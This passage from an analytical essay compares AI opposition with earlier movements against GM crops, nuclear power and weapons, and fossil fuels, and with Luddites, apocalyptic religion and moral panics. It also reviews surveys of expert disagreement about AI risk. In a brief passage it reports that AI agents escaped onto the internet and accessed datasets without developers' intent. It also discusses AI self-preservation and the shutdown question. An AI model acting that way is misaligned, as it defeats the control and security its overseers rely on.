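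One reader found the GM comparison interesting but complained that Harrison had not called Europe's strict rules a mistake, as nearly all of the most technically knowledgeable people do. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops. Another reader argued that people can learn tactics even from a movement with bad goals. They can, but a tactic that works whether or not the fear is justified could also stop useful AI, such as a program that reads medical scans. Mikhail Samin, who wants dangerous AI prevented everywhere and narrow AI allowed, worried that politicians would try to calm the public without understanding the technical problem. The resulting laws might be popular but do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

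### The wider set of cases

Harrison's other study responded to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that technologies such as electricity and the printing press always spread in the end. Harrison answered that AI might resemble electricity in its uses but not in what drives its development. Individual tinkerers developed much of early electrical technology, while large companies and rival states are developing AI.

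Harrison therefore looked for technologies with similar commercial or military drivers and opponents with similar motives, where protest might have influenced the result. Harrison found seven candidates and examined six, spending two to five hours on each, and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of restraint.

| Technology | Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
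|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Harvard halted a test called SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Geoengineering | British researchers cancelled a test called SPICE | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Ronald Reagan moved towards arms control in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gave up its weapons | 5–15 |
| Nuclear weapons | Sweden abandoned its programme | 1–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Britain strengthened its climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
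| Nuclear power | Germany closed its plants between 2011 and 2023 | 10–30 |
| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | Countries introduced the first bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| GM crops | Europe stopped new approvals | 30–50 |

The estimates originally rested on a mistake that a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out. Harrison had subtracted the chance of restraint without protest from 100 per cent, as if protest had made restraint certain. The right calculation is

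effect = P(restraint with protest) − P(restraint without protest).

If restraint had a 40 per cent chance without protest and a 55 per cent chance with it, protest added 15 percentage points, whereas the original method would give 60. Harrison corrected the definition, but the numbers are still one person's judgement after a few hours' reading, because nobody can observe the same country with and without its protesters.

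The choice of cases is a bigger problem. All six include some restraint, so they can show that protest sometimes precedes restraint but not how often protest fails. Another reader saw the opposite bias. When protesters stop a technology early, people may later assume it was never going to work, and historians forget the protest. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, makes a similar point about restraint in general. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, but the programmes that produced bombs are far better known.

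Maas's long list of abandoned technologies has weaknesses too. He suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. A reader of another post that listed the example asked whether poor batteries were a simpler explanation. If so, the electric car lost to a better product and is no precedent for giving up something valuable. A fairer sample would follow every technology from the time people first organised against it, whether or not it was later abandoned.

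The cases also differ in who stood to profit from the technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but nobody could easily charge for a cooler planet. The experiments that protesters stopped were run by universities, which had reputations to protect and no product to sell. CFCs were profitable, but DuPont, their leading maker, expected to profit from substitutes too. One estimate put the benefits of restricting CFCs at $3.5 trillion for the United States alone, against costs of $21 billion. AI companies expect to earn enormous sums from AI and have no substitute to sell instead.

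### Stopping reactors and stopping bombs

Many AI campaigners expect to need events like the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Those accidents strengthened existing opposition to nuclear power by giving vivid evidence that reactors could fail, and opponents still cite them. However, AI Impacts reports that regulation and public opposition began to raise the cost of building plants in about 1970, before any of these accidents. Fewer new plants meant less practice in building them cheaply, so the technology stayed expensive.

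Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by a researcher at Social Change Lab, draws the same lesson, that shocking events mostly amplify existing movements. In Germany, for example, anti-nuclear campaigners helped create the Green party around 1980, and a government that included the Greens agreed around 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010, a decision worth about €73 billion to energy companies. After Fukushima, Merkel reversed course amid huge protests and a threat to her party from the Greens in state elections. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy expensive.

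France kept its reactors after the same accidents. In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and concluded that national institutions explained much of why some achieved more than others. The French state gave opponents few ways to influence its decisions and had the power to carry them out. AI Impacts adds that an accident can push opinion in a direction experts did not intend. Chernobyl was a strong argument for better reactor designs, but many people took it as an argument against all reactors. A serious AI accident might likewise lead to a ban on the product involved without restricting the most advanced research.

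Stopping a reactor is also much easier than stopping a nuclear weapons programme. A reactor needs a site, permits and years of expensive construction, and nearby residents can delay all of them. A country without reactors can import electricity from its neighbours, as Italy does. Governments develop nuclear weapons in secret and fear that giving them up alone would leave their countries vulnerable to rivals.

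The movement against nuclear weapons still had some influence. In 1989 protesters in Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for that year, and the test site closed two years later. In the United States, the Nuclear Freeze campaign collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states. Reagan first accused its supporters of being Soviet dupes and later told them "I'm with you". But the superpowers never adopted the proposed freeze. The treaties that followed also depended on the support of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, so Harrison gives protest only 5 to 15 points of credit for them. Sweden and Kazakhstan renounced nuclear weapons completely, but neither was competing with an equal for world leadership.

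Restraining AI has some features in common with both blocking reactors and disarmament. Neighbours can block data centers much as they blocked reactors, though the company can build somewhere else. A pause on the most advanced AI is closer to disarmament, because rivals would have to trust or inspect one another. Restraint would also have to be more complete than it was for reactors. As AI Impacts explains, two nuclear plants produce roughly twice the waste of one, so stopping half of them removes about half the problem. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, stopping half the developers might achieve very little.

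### The climate movement

Climate campaigners had decades to prepare. The UN's panel of climate scientists published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the Paris Agreement in 2015. Greta Thunberg began her solitary protest outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, and Extinction Rebellion blocked central London in 2019. By then, scientists broadly agreed that people were warming the planet, and many voters had seen floods, fires and heatwaves for themselves.

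Harrison gives Extinction Rebellion a good deal of credit for Britain's 2019 decision to aim for net-zero emissions by 2050. The estimate of 40 to 70 points looks too high for that decision. Britain already had a legally binding climate target from 2008, and ministers asked their official advisers about a net-zero date in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion began blocking bridges. Protest may well have made the decision faster and politically easier. The evidence on Just Stop Oil concerned support for a moderate environmental group, so it doesn't help settle how much protest changed policy.

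The climate movement is a weaker precedent for stopping a technology. Global carbon dioxide emissions are well above 1990 levels, despite reports, treaties and marches. The movement has done more to speed up replacements, such as solar power, than to persuade people to go without energy. The most powerful forms of AI have no similar replacement that would provide AI's benefits, unless specialised systems turn out to be good enough.

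AI campaigners also lack the climate movement's scientific agreement. One critic on a forum for effective altruists compared blockading an AI company to holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. The comparison is unfair, since many leading AI researchers consider extinction a serious possibility, but the lack of agreement is a real difficulty. A climate protester asked for evidence can cite an official body whose conclusions nearly every government accepts. AI protesters can cite researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, but their opponents can cite others, such as Yann LeCun, who disagree.

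The comparison is more mixed on visible harm. People can already see higher electricity bills, lost work and chatbots that harm children, and these grievances have helped to fill local meetings, but they cannot see an extinction that has not happened. Waging Nonviolence listed grievances, shocking events, leaders, resources and political openings as the ingredients of a movement, and in June 2025 it found no movement to hold AI to account. That judgement was out of date by the end of 2026, though most people had joined because of the visible harms.

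### Where AI differs

Military rivalry makes restraint harder in AI than in farming. Europe's moratorium on GM crops caused a trade dispute but raised no fear of military defeat, whereas American and Chinese officials see falling behind in AI as a military risk. Rivalry does not rule out restraint, since public pressure influenced even Reagan's nuclear policy, but he could negotiate with the Soviet Union, and inspectors could count missiles.

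AI also spreads quickly, because anyone who copies a trained model's files has the model, while someone who steals a reactor design still has to build the reactor. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent a new invention much more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading. That favours acting early. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread to more countries and AI companies automate their own research. Most AI chips are still in American data centers, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Europe could decide against GM crops years after farmers elsewhere had planted them, but a government that waits as long to restrict AI may be able to control far less of it.

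More than a billion people now use AI, many of them every day, while GM food offered European shoppers almost no obvious benefit. Such wide use makes a ban on existing AI products very unlikely. It is less of an obstacle to a pause on training more powerful models, because people could keep the ones they have. But users have come to expect regular improvements, and companies would tell them what they were missing.

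Disagreement among experts may be the easiest of these differences to change. A clear demonstration of danger could lead researchers to agree, as the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 did for CFCs. However, CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly enough for governments to act after the discovery. People who expect a sudden loss of control over AI cannot count on a warning that leaves time for a treaty.

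### The nuclear analogy in AI research

Academics and officials compare AI with nuclear technology more than with GM crops or climate change. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These cover the early years of a dangerous technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz accepts the usual objections, including that AI is software with many ordinary uses, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about its risks. She argues that the comparison can still be useful for purposes that do not require close similarity.

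One reason to cite precedents is to borrow concepts from them. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Comparing the proposal with nuclear deterrence can clarify its weak points even for readers who reject it, such as uncertainty about whether a state could detect a rival's project in time.

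The nuclear record also contains warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one of the reviewed works concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. China might see an AI treaty that froze the present American lead in much the same way. Toby Ord draws another warning from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. If the wartime project could not keep its secrets, an AI laboratory should not rely on a secure lead to give it time for safety work at the last minute.

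Finally, history can make a radical idea easier to discuss. Serious officials once proposed that nations hand over control of the most powerful technology in the world, so a similar proposal for AI would have a precedent. The precedent is of fairly modest help, because the officials did not succeed.

Hatz is persuasive about concepts and imagination, but warnings depend more on the analogy than she suggests. Someone who warns that a nuclear institution would fail for AI has to know why it worked for nuclear technology, which is again a question about causes. Her selection of works also favours her conclusion, because she included only writing that engages closely with nuclear history and makes recommendations for AI, excluding people who examined the comparison and found nothing useful to recommend.

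Critics of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, say that states do not agree on the danger of AI, that inspectors cannot find software the way they find uranium, and that the IAEA has itself failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that training advanced AI requires expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, both of which are physical. It also points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors and became extensive later. The argument about equipment works for training new models but not for models whose files are already public, and chips do not give off radiation that inspectors could detect.

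Every lesson from the superpowers' conflict also comes from a single history. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without the treaties to see whether they were the reason. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by making smaller comparisons. Dozens of countries have decided whether to build reactors, and enough states have started weapons programmes for a historian to compare Sweden, which gave its programme up, with countries that went on to build a bomb. These comparisons don't show whether rival great powers would give up a decisive technology before anyone had used it, which is the question that matters most to people who fear superhuman AI. The closest attempt was the Baruch Plan, which failed even though it was proposed after the bombing of Hiroshima.

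## Comparing opponents to Luddites, believers and moral panics

Some comparisons in the AI dispute are about people. Critics class an opponent as a Luddite, a religious believer or someone caught up in a moral panic, and anyone who accepts the description has little reason to listen to the opponent's argument. Comparisons to GM crops or nuclear weapons are different, because campaigners use them to make claims about what can happen to a technology.

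### The Luddites and what they broke

Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2022) defines a Luddite as a person who opposes change, especially technological change. The original Luddites were skilled textile workers, mostly in the English Midlands and North, who had used machines all their lives. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) says they were active from March 1811 to April 1817, most intensely from 1811 to 1813. The Luddites claimed to follow Ned Ludd, a commander they had made up.

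Stocking makers in Nottinghamshire used knitting frames but objected to one kind, the wide frame. Employers used it to make cheap material that less skilled workers cut and sewed into poor-quality stockings. Employers were also hiring people who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. At first, some stocking makers broke into workshops and disabled wide frames by removing wires. They began smashing frames on 11 March 1811. In Yorkshire, the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. A new shearing frame could do their work. Crowds in Lancashire attacked factories that used steam-powered looms, often during food riots.

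Machines were only one of the Luddites' grievances. Britain's trade restrictions during the war with Napoleon had cut off export markets, and food was expensive. Workers also had few legal ways to respond. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* explains that Parliament had repealed many laws protecting their trades and had banned unions in 1799. The Luddites wanted minimum wages as well as limits on machinery.

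The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". A strike fails if someone else does the work, and that was likely when knitters lived in scattered villages, had no strike funds and rented their frames from the employer. Breaking the frames stopped production even if others were willing to work. The threat of more damage also gave a small local employer a reason to restore wages. Hobsbawm distinguished this tactic from attacks meant to keep out labour-saving machines, and he thought attacks of that kind were surprisingly few. They could also be selective. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning machines with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories.

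The government sent 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to fight in Portugal and Spain in 1808. It also used spies, and courts could sentence machine-breakers to death or to transportation to Australia. The Luddites sometimes harmed people as well as machines. George Mellor and others murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, in 1812, and the authorities executed Mellor the following January.

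Luddism ended partly because of this repression and partly because the government lifted the trade restrictions, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions. Hobsbawm argued that machine-breaking sometimes delayed mechanisation. Farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in 1830, for example, and the machines never returned on the same scale. He admitted that nobody can tell how much of this was due to the workers and how much to employers' own dislike of the machines. He was writing to defend the early labour movement, so his estimate of its success may be generous. His evidence that the rioters chose their targets is much stronger.

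### An insult and its defenders

David Friedberg, an investor who advises the White House, has called the fear that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea", according to Michigan Public's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026). When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium on data centers in December 2025, a *Washington Post* editorial said it would make the Luddites look good. Sanders replied that he was not a Luddite. In *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, Nichols (2026) thinks he had no reason to be ashamed of the name.

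The Luddite insult has an economic argument behind it. In a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen traced the fear of job losses to the mechanical loom and blamed it on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that machines make goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and that producing those things creates new jobs. He expects the same from AI, even if it replaces all existing human labour.

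This has been broadly right in the long run, but the Luddites were worried about their own trades and wages. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. The rest of the gains came too late for a cropper who lost his living in 1812. The argument is also weaker if AI can do the new jobs too. Lower prices help people who have an income, and people whose labour nobody needs would have to get one from something other than work.

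Brian Merchant has done the most to rehabilitate the Luddites in the AI debate. His book *Blood in the Machine* (2023), in a passage Karpf quotes, describes the popular image of the Luddite as "doomed and at least a little dumb". In the podcast interview *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he says the Luddites were really fighting over who controlled the work. Factory owners ignored laws on apprenticeship and quality, much as he thinks Uber later got around taxi rules, and Parliament sided with the owners. Some people at the time proposed taxing machine-made cloth to support workers, which shows they could imagine keeping the machines on different terms.

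Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers about AI, including translators and illustrators, though he acknowledges that they partly selected themselves by answering his appeals for stories. Many told him that AI had made their work less skilled or less satisfying. He argues that managers can use the threat of AI to hold down wages even when AI does the job badly. His comparison with the Luddites is more useful than the insult because it proposes a cause, workers' lack of bargaining power, that researchers can look for in both periods. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, also describes the Luddites as concerned with who set the terms of technological change.

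Binfield objects to using "Luddite" either as an insult or as a modern badge. That seems too strict, since historians learn a good deal by comparing periods, but some admirers stretch the name too far. Nichols cites a poll in which 77 per cent of Americans saw AI as a possible threat to humanity and counts such people among potential Luddites. Zhou (2026), in *Why Is the AI-Era "Luddite Movement" Happening in America?*, applies the name to opponents of data centers. The original Luddites were defending their trades, whereas a homeowner may oppose a data center because of electricity bills. Nor did the Luddites fear that shearing frames might kill everyone, as some people now fear of AI.

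### Where the Luddite parallel fails

The last of these differences matters most for the AI safety camp. The Luddites complained about who gained from machines that worked as their owners intended, whereas Yudkowsky and his allies fear machines that nobody will be able to control. Many of them are enthusiastic about technology in general, and better wages would not address their concern. The parallel fits unions and some of the AI ethics camp much better.

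International rivalry is another difference. Merchant's interviewer likened the Napoleonic Wars to today's rivalry with China, but Merchant replied that the comparison partly fails because Britain was not racing another country to build the first factories. He dismisses most talk of a race with China as an excuse for deregulation. But even if companies exaggerate the race, officials who believe in it will be harder to persuade than a Parliament with no military stake in mechanisation would have been.

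Workers today also have different means of resistance from the Luddites. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) says that the people whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation. The Luddites were skilled too, so the legal right to organise is probably the bigger change. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Sabotage would also be less effective now, because a large AI company can move its computing to another building, while a village hosier with broken frames could not fill his orders.

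Some of today's self-described Luddites are programmers whose software has long replaced other people's work. In *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, Goedecke (2026) compares his fellow programmers to the mechanics who built the looms. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that programmers are wrong about what AI will do to them. Goedecke himself recounts that employers used better machines to replace the mechanics too, about fifty years after the Luddites rose up.

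### Apocalypse and paradise

Comparisons with religion are older than the current factions. In an influential example, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Both groups of writers divided the world into good and bad, felt alienated from it, and expected a perfect new world whose inhabitants would have purified bodies. In the modern version, people would escape the body by copying their minds into machines, and evolution and accelerating technological progress, instead of God, would guarantee that all this happened. Geraci also thought that such promises helped researchers win prestige and funding.

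The writers Geraci discussed were mostly hopeful. Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL thesis, extends the comparison to people who expect disaster. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres calls the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists a "clash of eschatologies" within one faith. An eschatology is a doctrine about the end of the world, judgement and heaven. Torres compares the singularity, the moment when machines surpass people, to the Rapture, and an AI catastrophe to the Last Judgement. Cryonics, the freezing of corpses in the hope of reviving them, corresponds to resurrection. In Torres's account, both groups want a civilisation that spreads through many galaxies, and they disagree mainly about when to build the machines that would make it possible.

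Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian and later belonged to the transhumanist movement, and so writes with an insider's knowledge and perhaps a former believer's anger. The account fits Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, fairly well. It doesn't fit Andreessen, as the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan points out, because Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL thesis polemical and says it leaves out other strands in AI's history. The disagreement about timing is also larger than Torres implies. If building superhuman AI too early would kill everyone, people who want to wait and people who want to hurry disagree about nearly everything that matters in practice.

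Brennan accepts part of the comparison, joking that Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutherans. Brennan says that at some parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, half the guests think the other half are driving humanity to extinction. People who share so much would have good reason to emphasize their differences.

Andreessen applies the religious comparison only to his opponents. His 2023 essay called concern about AI risk a "millenarian apocalypse cult". As evidence, he quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, inserting details about AI in brackets. The definition requires a new, purified world after the disaster, and for this he supplied "AI bans", though hardly anybody expects bans to create such a world. His own claim in the essay that AI may save the world and improve everything people care about fits some parts of the definition more easily than his opponents' concern does.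 After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, he wrote that those who preach for an apocalypse cult are responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson.

The usual reply is that a belief's resemblance to religion isn't evidence for or against it. Warnings that nuclear war could cause a global famine also feature a sinful humanity, fire from the sky and a few survivors, but people assess them by modelling soot and harvests. Andreessen conceded the principle when he wrote that arguments deserve consideration on their merits. In his better objections, which don't depend on the comparison to cults, he argued that a machine has no evolved drive to survive and so won't want to kill anyone, and he asked what observation could prove the doomers wrong. Safety researchers answer the first objection with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical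 AI that harms people without being alive or hating them. The second is a fair question, and people who predict catastrophe should answer it.

The resemblance affects how much weight to give the number of believers. If stories of doom or paradise attract people whether or not they are true, thousands of signatures are weaker evidence than they look, on either side. This is less of a reason to doubt someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades building neural networks before he became publicly alarmed about them.

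### When predictions fail

Critics also use the comparison to predict how believers will behave. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, followed the group around Dorothy Martin, who had said that a flood would destroy much of the world in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when nothing happened the group became more committed and began seeking converts. The study popularised cognitive dissonance, the theory that people change their beliefs or behaviour to relieve the discomfort of a contradiction. The study suggests that people who expect an AI catastrophe by a certain date will become more fervent if the date passes without one.

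Yudkowsky drew on the same case in a 2007 essay about how groups become extreme. He proposed that doubters leave after a failed prediction, so the remaining members are more convinced on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

The historical record may not support the story. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used archives to argue that Martin recanted, her group dissolved and its attempts to win converts stopped. He also accuses the researchers of inventing psychic messages and manipulating the group, which, if true, would mean they partly caused what they claimed to observe. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the events at the climax of the study.

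The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* describes the book as still prominent in social psychology nearly seventy years after it appeared. SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, reproduces a passage from that article noting that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the theory itself. That is reasonable, because cognitive dissonance also rests on laboratory experiments. But nobody should now cite Martin's followers as proof of what AI forecasters will do. It would be better to check the forecasters' own records for whether they revise their dates and confidence when they turn out to be wrong.

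### The five signs of a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a study of how the British press and authorities reacted to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. He called the people the public blamed "folk devils". In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising a moral panic.

| Criterion | What it requires | The AI dispute |
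|---|---|---|
| Concern | Measurable worry about a group or its behaviour | In the poll that Nichols cites, 77 per cent of Americans saw AI as a possible threat to humanity |
| Hostility | Anger at the people held responsible | Michigan Public reports that graduating students booed technology leaders who praised AI |
| Consensus | Wide agreement, at least in part of society, that the threat is serious | In a Gallup poll that Zhou cites, 71 per cent opposed data centers in their own communities; there is less agreement about extinction |
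| Disproportionality | Worry far greater than the threat warrants | Depends on how large the threat is |
| Volatility | Worry that erupts suddenly and then subsides | Worry rose quickly after ChatGPT's release but had not subsided by December 2026 |

Concern is easy to show, and there is a good deal of hostility, though chief executives are unusual folk devils because they can afford lobbyists. Whether there is consensus depends on the question. Volatility is a poor fit so far, because opposition that has kept growing for almost four years is hard to call a brief outburst. The survival of groups such as PauseAI wouldn't rule out a panic, since Goode and Ben-Yehuda allowed that a panic may leave laws and organisations behind.

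Disproportionality decides the matter, because the other four criteria could describe a sensible reaction to a real emergency. It requires comparing the level of worry with the size of the danger. Suppose that AI has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. The expected number of deaths is

8.2 billion × 1/1,000 = 8.2 million.

If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is about eight, and marches and new laws would be an absurd response. They would be understandable if the chance were much higher. Judging whether the reaction is disproportionate therefore requires choosing a probability, and the camps disagree about that probability. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely would say that the public is strangely calm.

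The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington made a similar complaint in 1986 about research on street robbery, arguing that scholars who spoke of moral panics had no standard for how much concern would be justified. Researchers can sometimes supply such a standard for AI's present effects, for example by measuring how much water a data center uses and comparing the result with protesters' claims. Goode and Ben-Yehuda recommended this kind of check, looking for invented or exaggerated figures and for harms that get far more attention than equally serious ones. Such checks are much less useful for judging concern about an event that has never happened.

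Andreessen wrote that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, and he granted that some technologies have caused harm. But he also defined a moral panic as irrational by nature, so when he applied the term to AI, he assumed that the fears were irrational without showing it. His evidence came from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears about new inventions. A collection of foolish fears can't show how many other fears were justified. In the 1920s, for example, doctors correctly warned that leaded petrol would poison people.

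### Whether companies feed the panic

Andreessen blames activists and paid experts for the panic, while in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026), Luccioni and LaCroix blame the industry. In Cohen's account of moral panics, officials, editors and other guardians of morality turn the public against a relatively weak group, the "folk devil". Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI reverses this pattern, because the main people spreading the alarm are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In their account, the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful machine rather than a group of people.

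Like critics in the AI ethics camp, they think companies gain from such warnings, which make their products sound powerful and distract people from present harms. The term "AI" helps the companies because it is vague enough to cover both a small program that detects tumours and a hypothetical superintelligence. Protesters who denounce "AI" as a single threat therefore end up repeating the companies' sales pitch.

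Luccioni and LaCroix's best example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and accessed datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They complain that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like a machine's odd behaviour. They would rather ask whether OpenAI had broken ordinary rules on security and product safety. That is sensible, but a company can be liable for what its agents did even if the agents are dangerous and acted in ways their developers had not intended.

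The argument that warnings about AI are industry marketing fits poorly with their history. Norbert Wiener, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried about AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and MIRI and PauseAI sell no models. Companies may profit from repeating warnings they did not invent. The industry is also divided. Andreessen, who invests in AI, calls the alarm a hysterical cult and has paid for campaigns against the regulation it inspires, which would be odd if alarm were such good marketing. Hoes and Gilardi also found, in experiments with headlines, that reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms.

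Luccioni and LaCroix treat local resistance to data centers as a reaction to real pressure on electricity, water and land, so the main candidate for a panic is the fear of catastrophe. They call that fear speculative and inflated but don't estimate the risk, so their diagnosis, like Andreessen's, depends on an unproved judgement that the fear is exaggerated. Their advice to name the specific technology and harm is useful even to people who reject the diagnosis, and Piqua's voters had already done so when they banned data centers.

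## Whether beliefs, interests or identities explain the camps

Calling opponents Luddites implies that they are protecting their livelihoods, calling them cultists implies that they are following their group, and calling them victims of a panic implies that they have the facts wrong. Without the insults, these are three serious explanations of the camps, based on interests, identities and beliefs.

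| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Positions follow money and jobs | People who pay a price for their position and keep it |
| Identities | People adopt their group's whole package of positions and judge a proposal by who makes it | Members who pick and choose, and proposals that win the same support whoever makes them |
| Beliefs | Camps differ on specific factual claims, and people move when the evidence changes | Opponents who agree on the facts, or people whom no evidence moves |

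Most people in the dispute fit all three explanations. A safety researcher, for example, may fear a catastrophe, earn a salary for trying to prevent one and have friends who share the fear. A match between jobs and opinions also doesn't show that the jobs produced the opinions, because people who already fear AI look for jobs in AI safety. The explanations are easier to tell apart in people whose beliefs, income and friends favor different camps.

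### What AI experts believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for specific disagreements among people who work with AI. Field emailed 1,090 of them, mostly people who had papers at a large machine learning conference. The 111 who responded used a five-point scale to rate nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

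The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that we could switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". They resemble the disagreement over AI's mind that Anthis and colleagues found in newspapers and interviews. This supports the view that beliefs explain the camps, since people's opinions about the danger were related to how they expected the technology to behave.

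But these are clusters of answers, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements, which is a sensible position that no camp campaigns for.

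Field also asked how well people knew the ideas behind the warnings. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping itself running. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, which means supervising work that people can't fully check. Among those who knew it well, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

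Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and considering the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Worried people also have more reason to read about the subject. The identity explanation predicts the same correlation, because newcomers to the AI safety community pick up its vocabulary along with its conclusions.

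To see whether arguments change minds, Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. None had a statistically significant effect. However, only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could have detected only a large change. It also tested a few pages of argument, so it does not show how people would respond to new evidence.

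Asking the same people the same questions today would be a better test. In the survey, 42 per cent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 per cent thought existing methods could produce it. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so if their answers have hardly changed, something other than evidence probably explains them.

### Where the arguments diverge

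Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of survey answers. They released the analysis in December 2025 and later extended it to cover guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break down what each guest said about AI's risks into five kinds of premises: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find root disagreements, which are those that do not follow from another disagreement.

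Some kinds of premise made up a larger share of the root disagreements than of all the premises, so people disagreed about those kinds more often than about others.

| Kind of premise | Extinction: root disagreements | Extinction: premises | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
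| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

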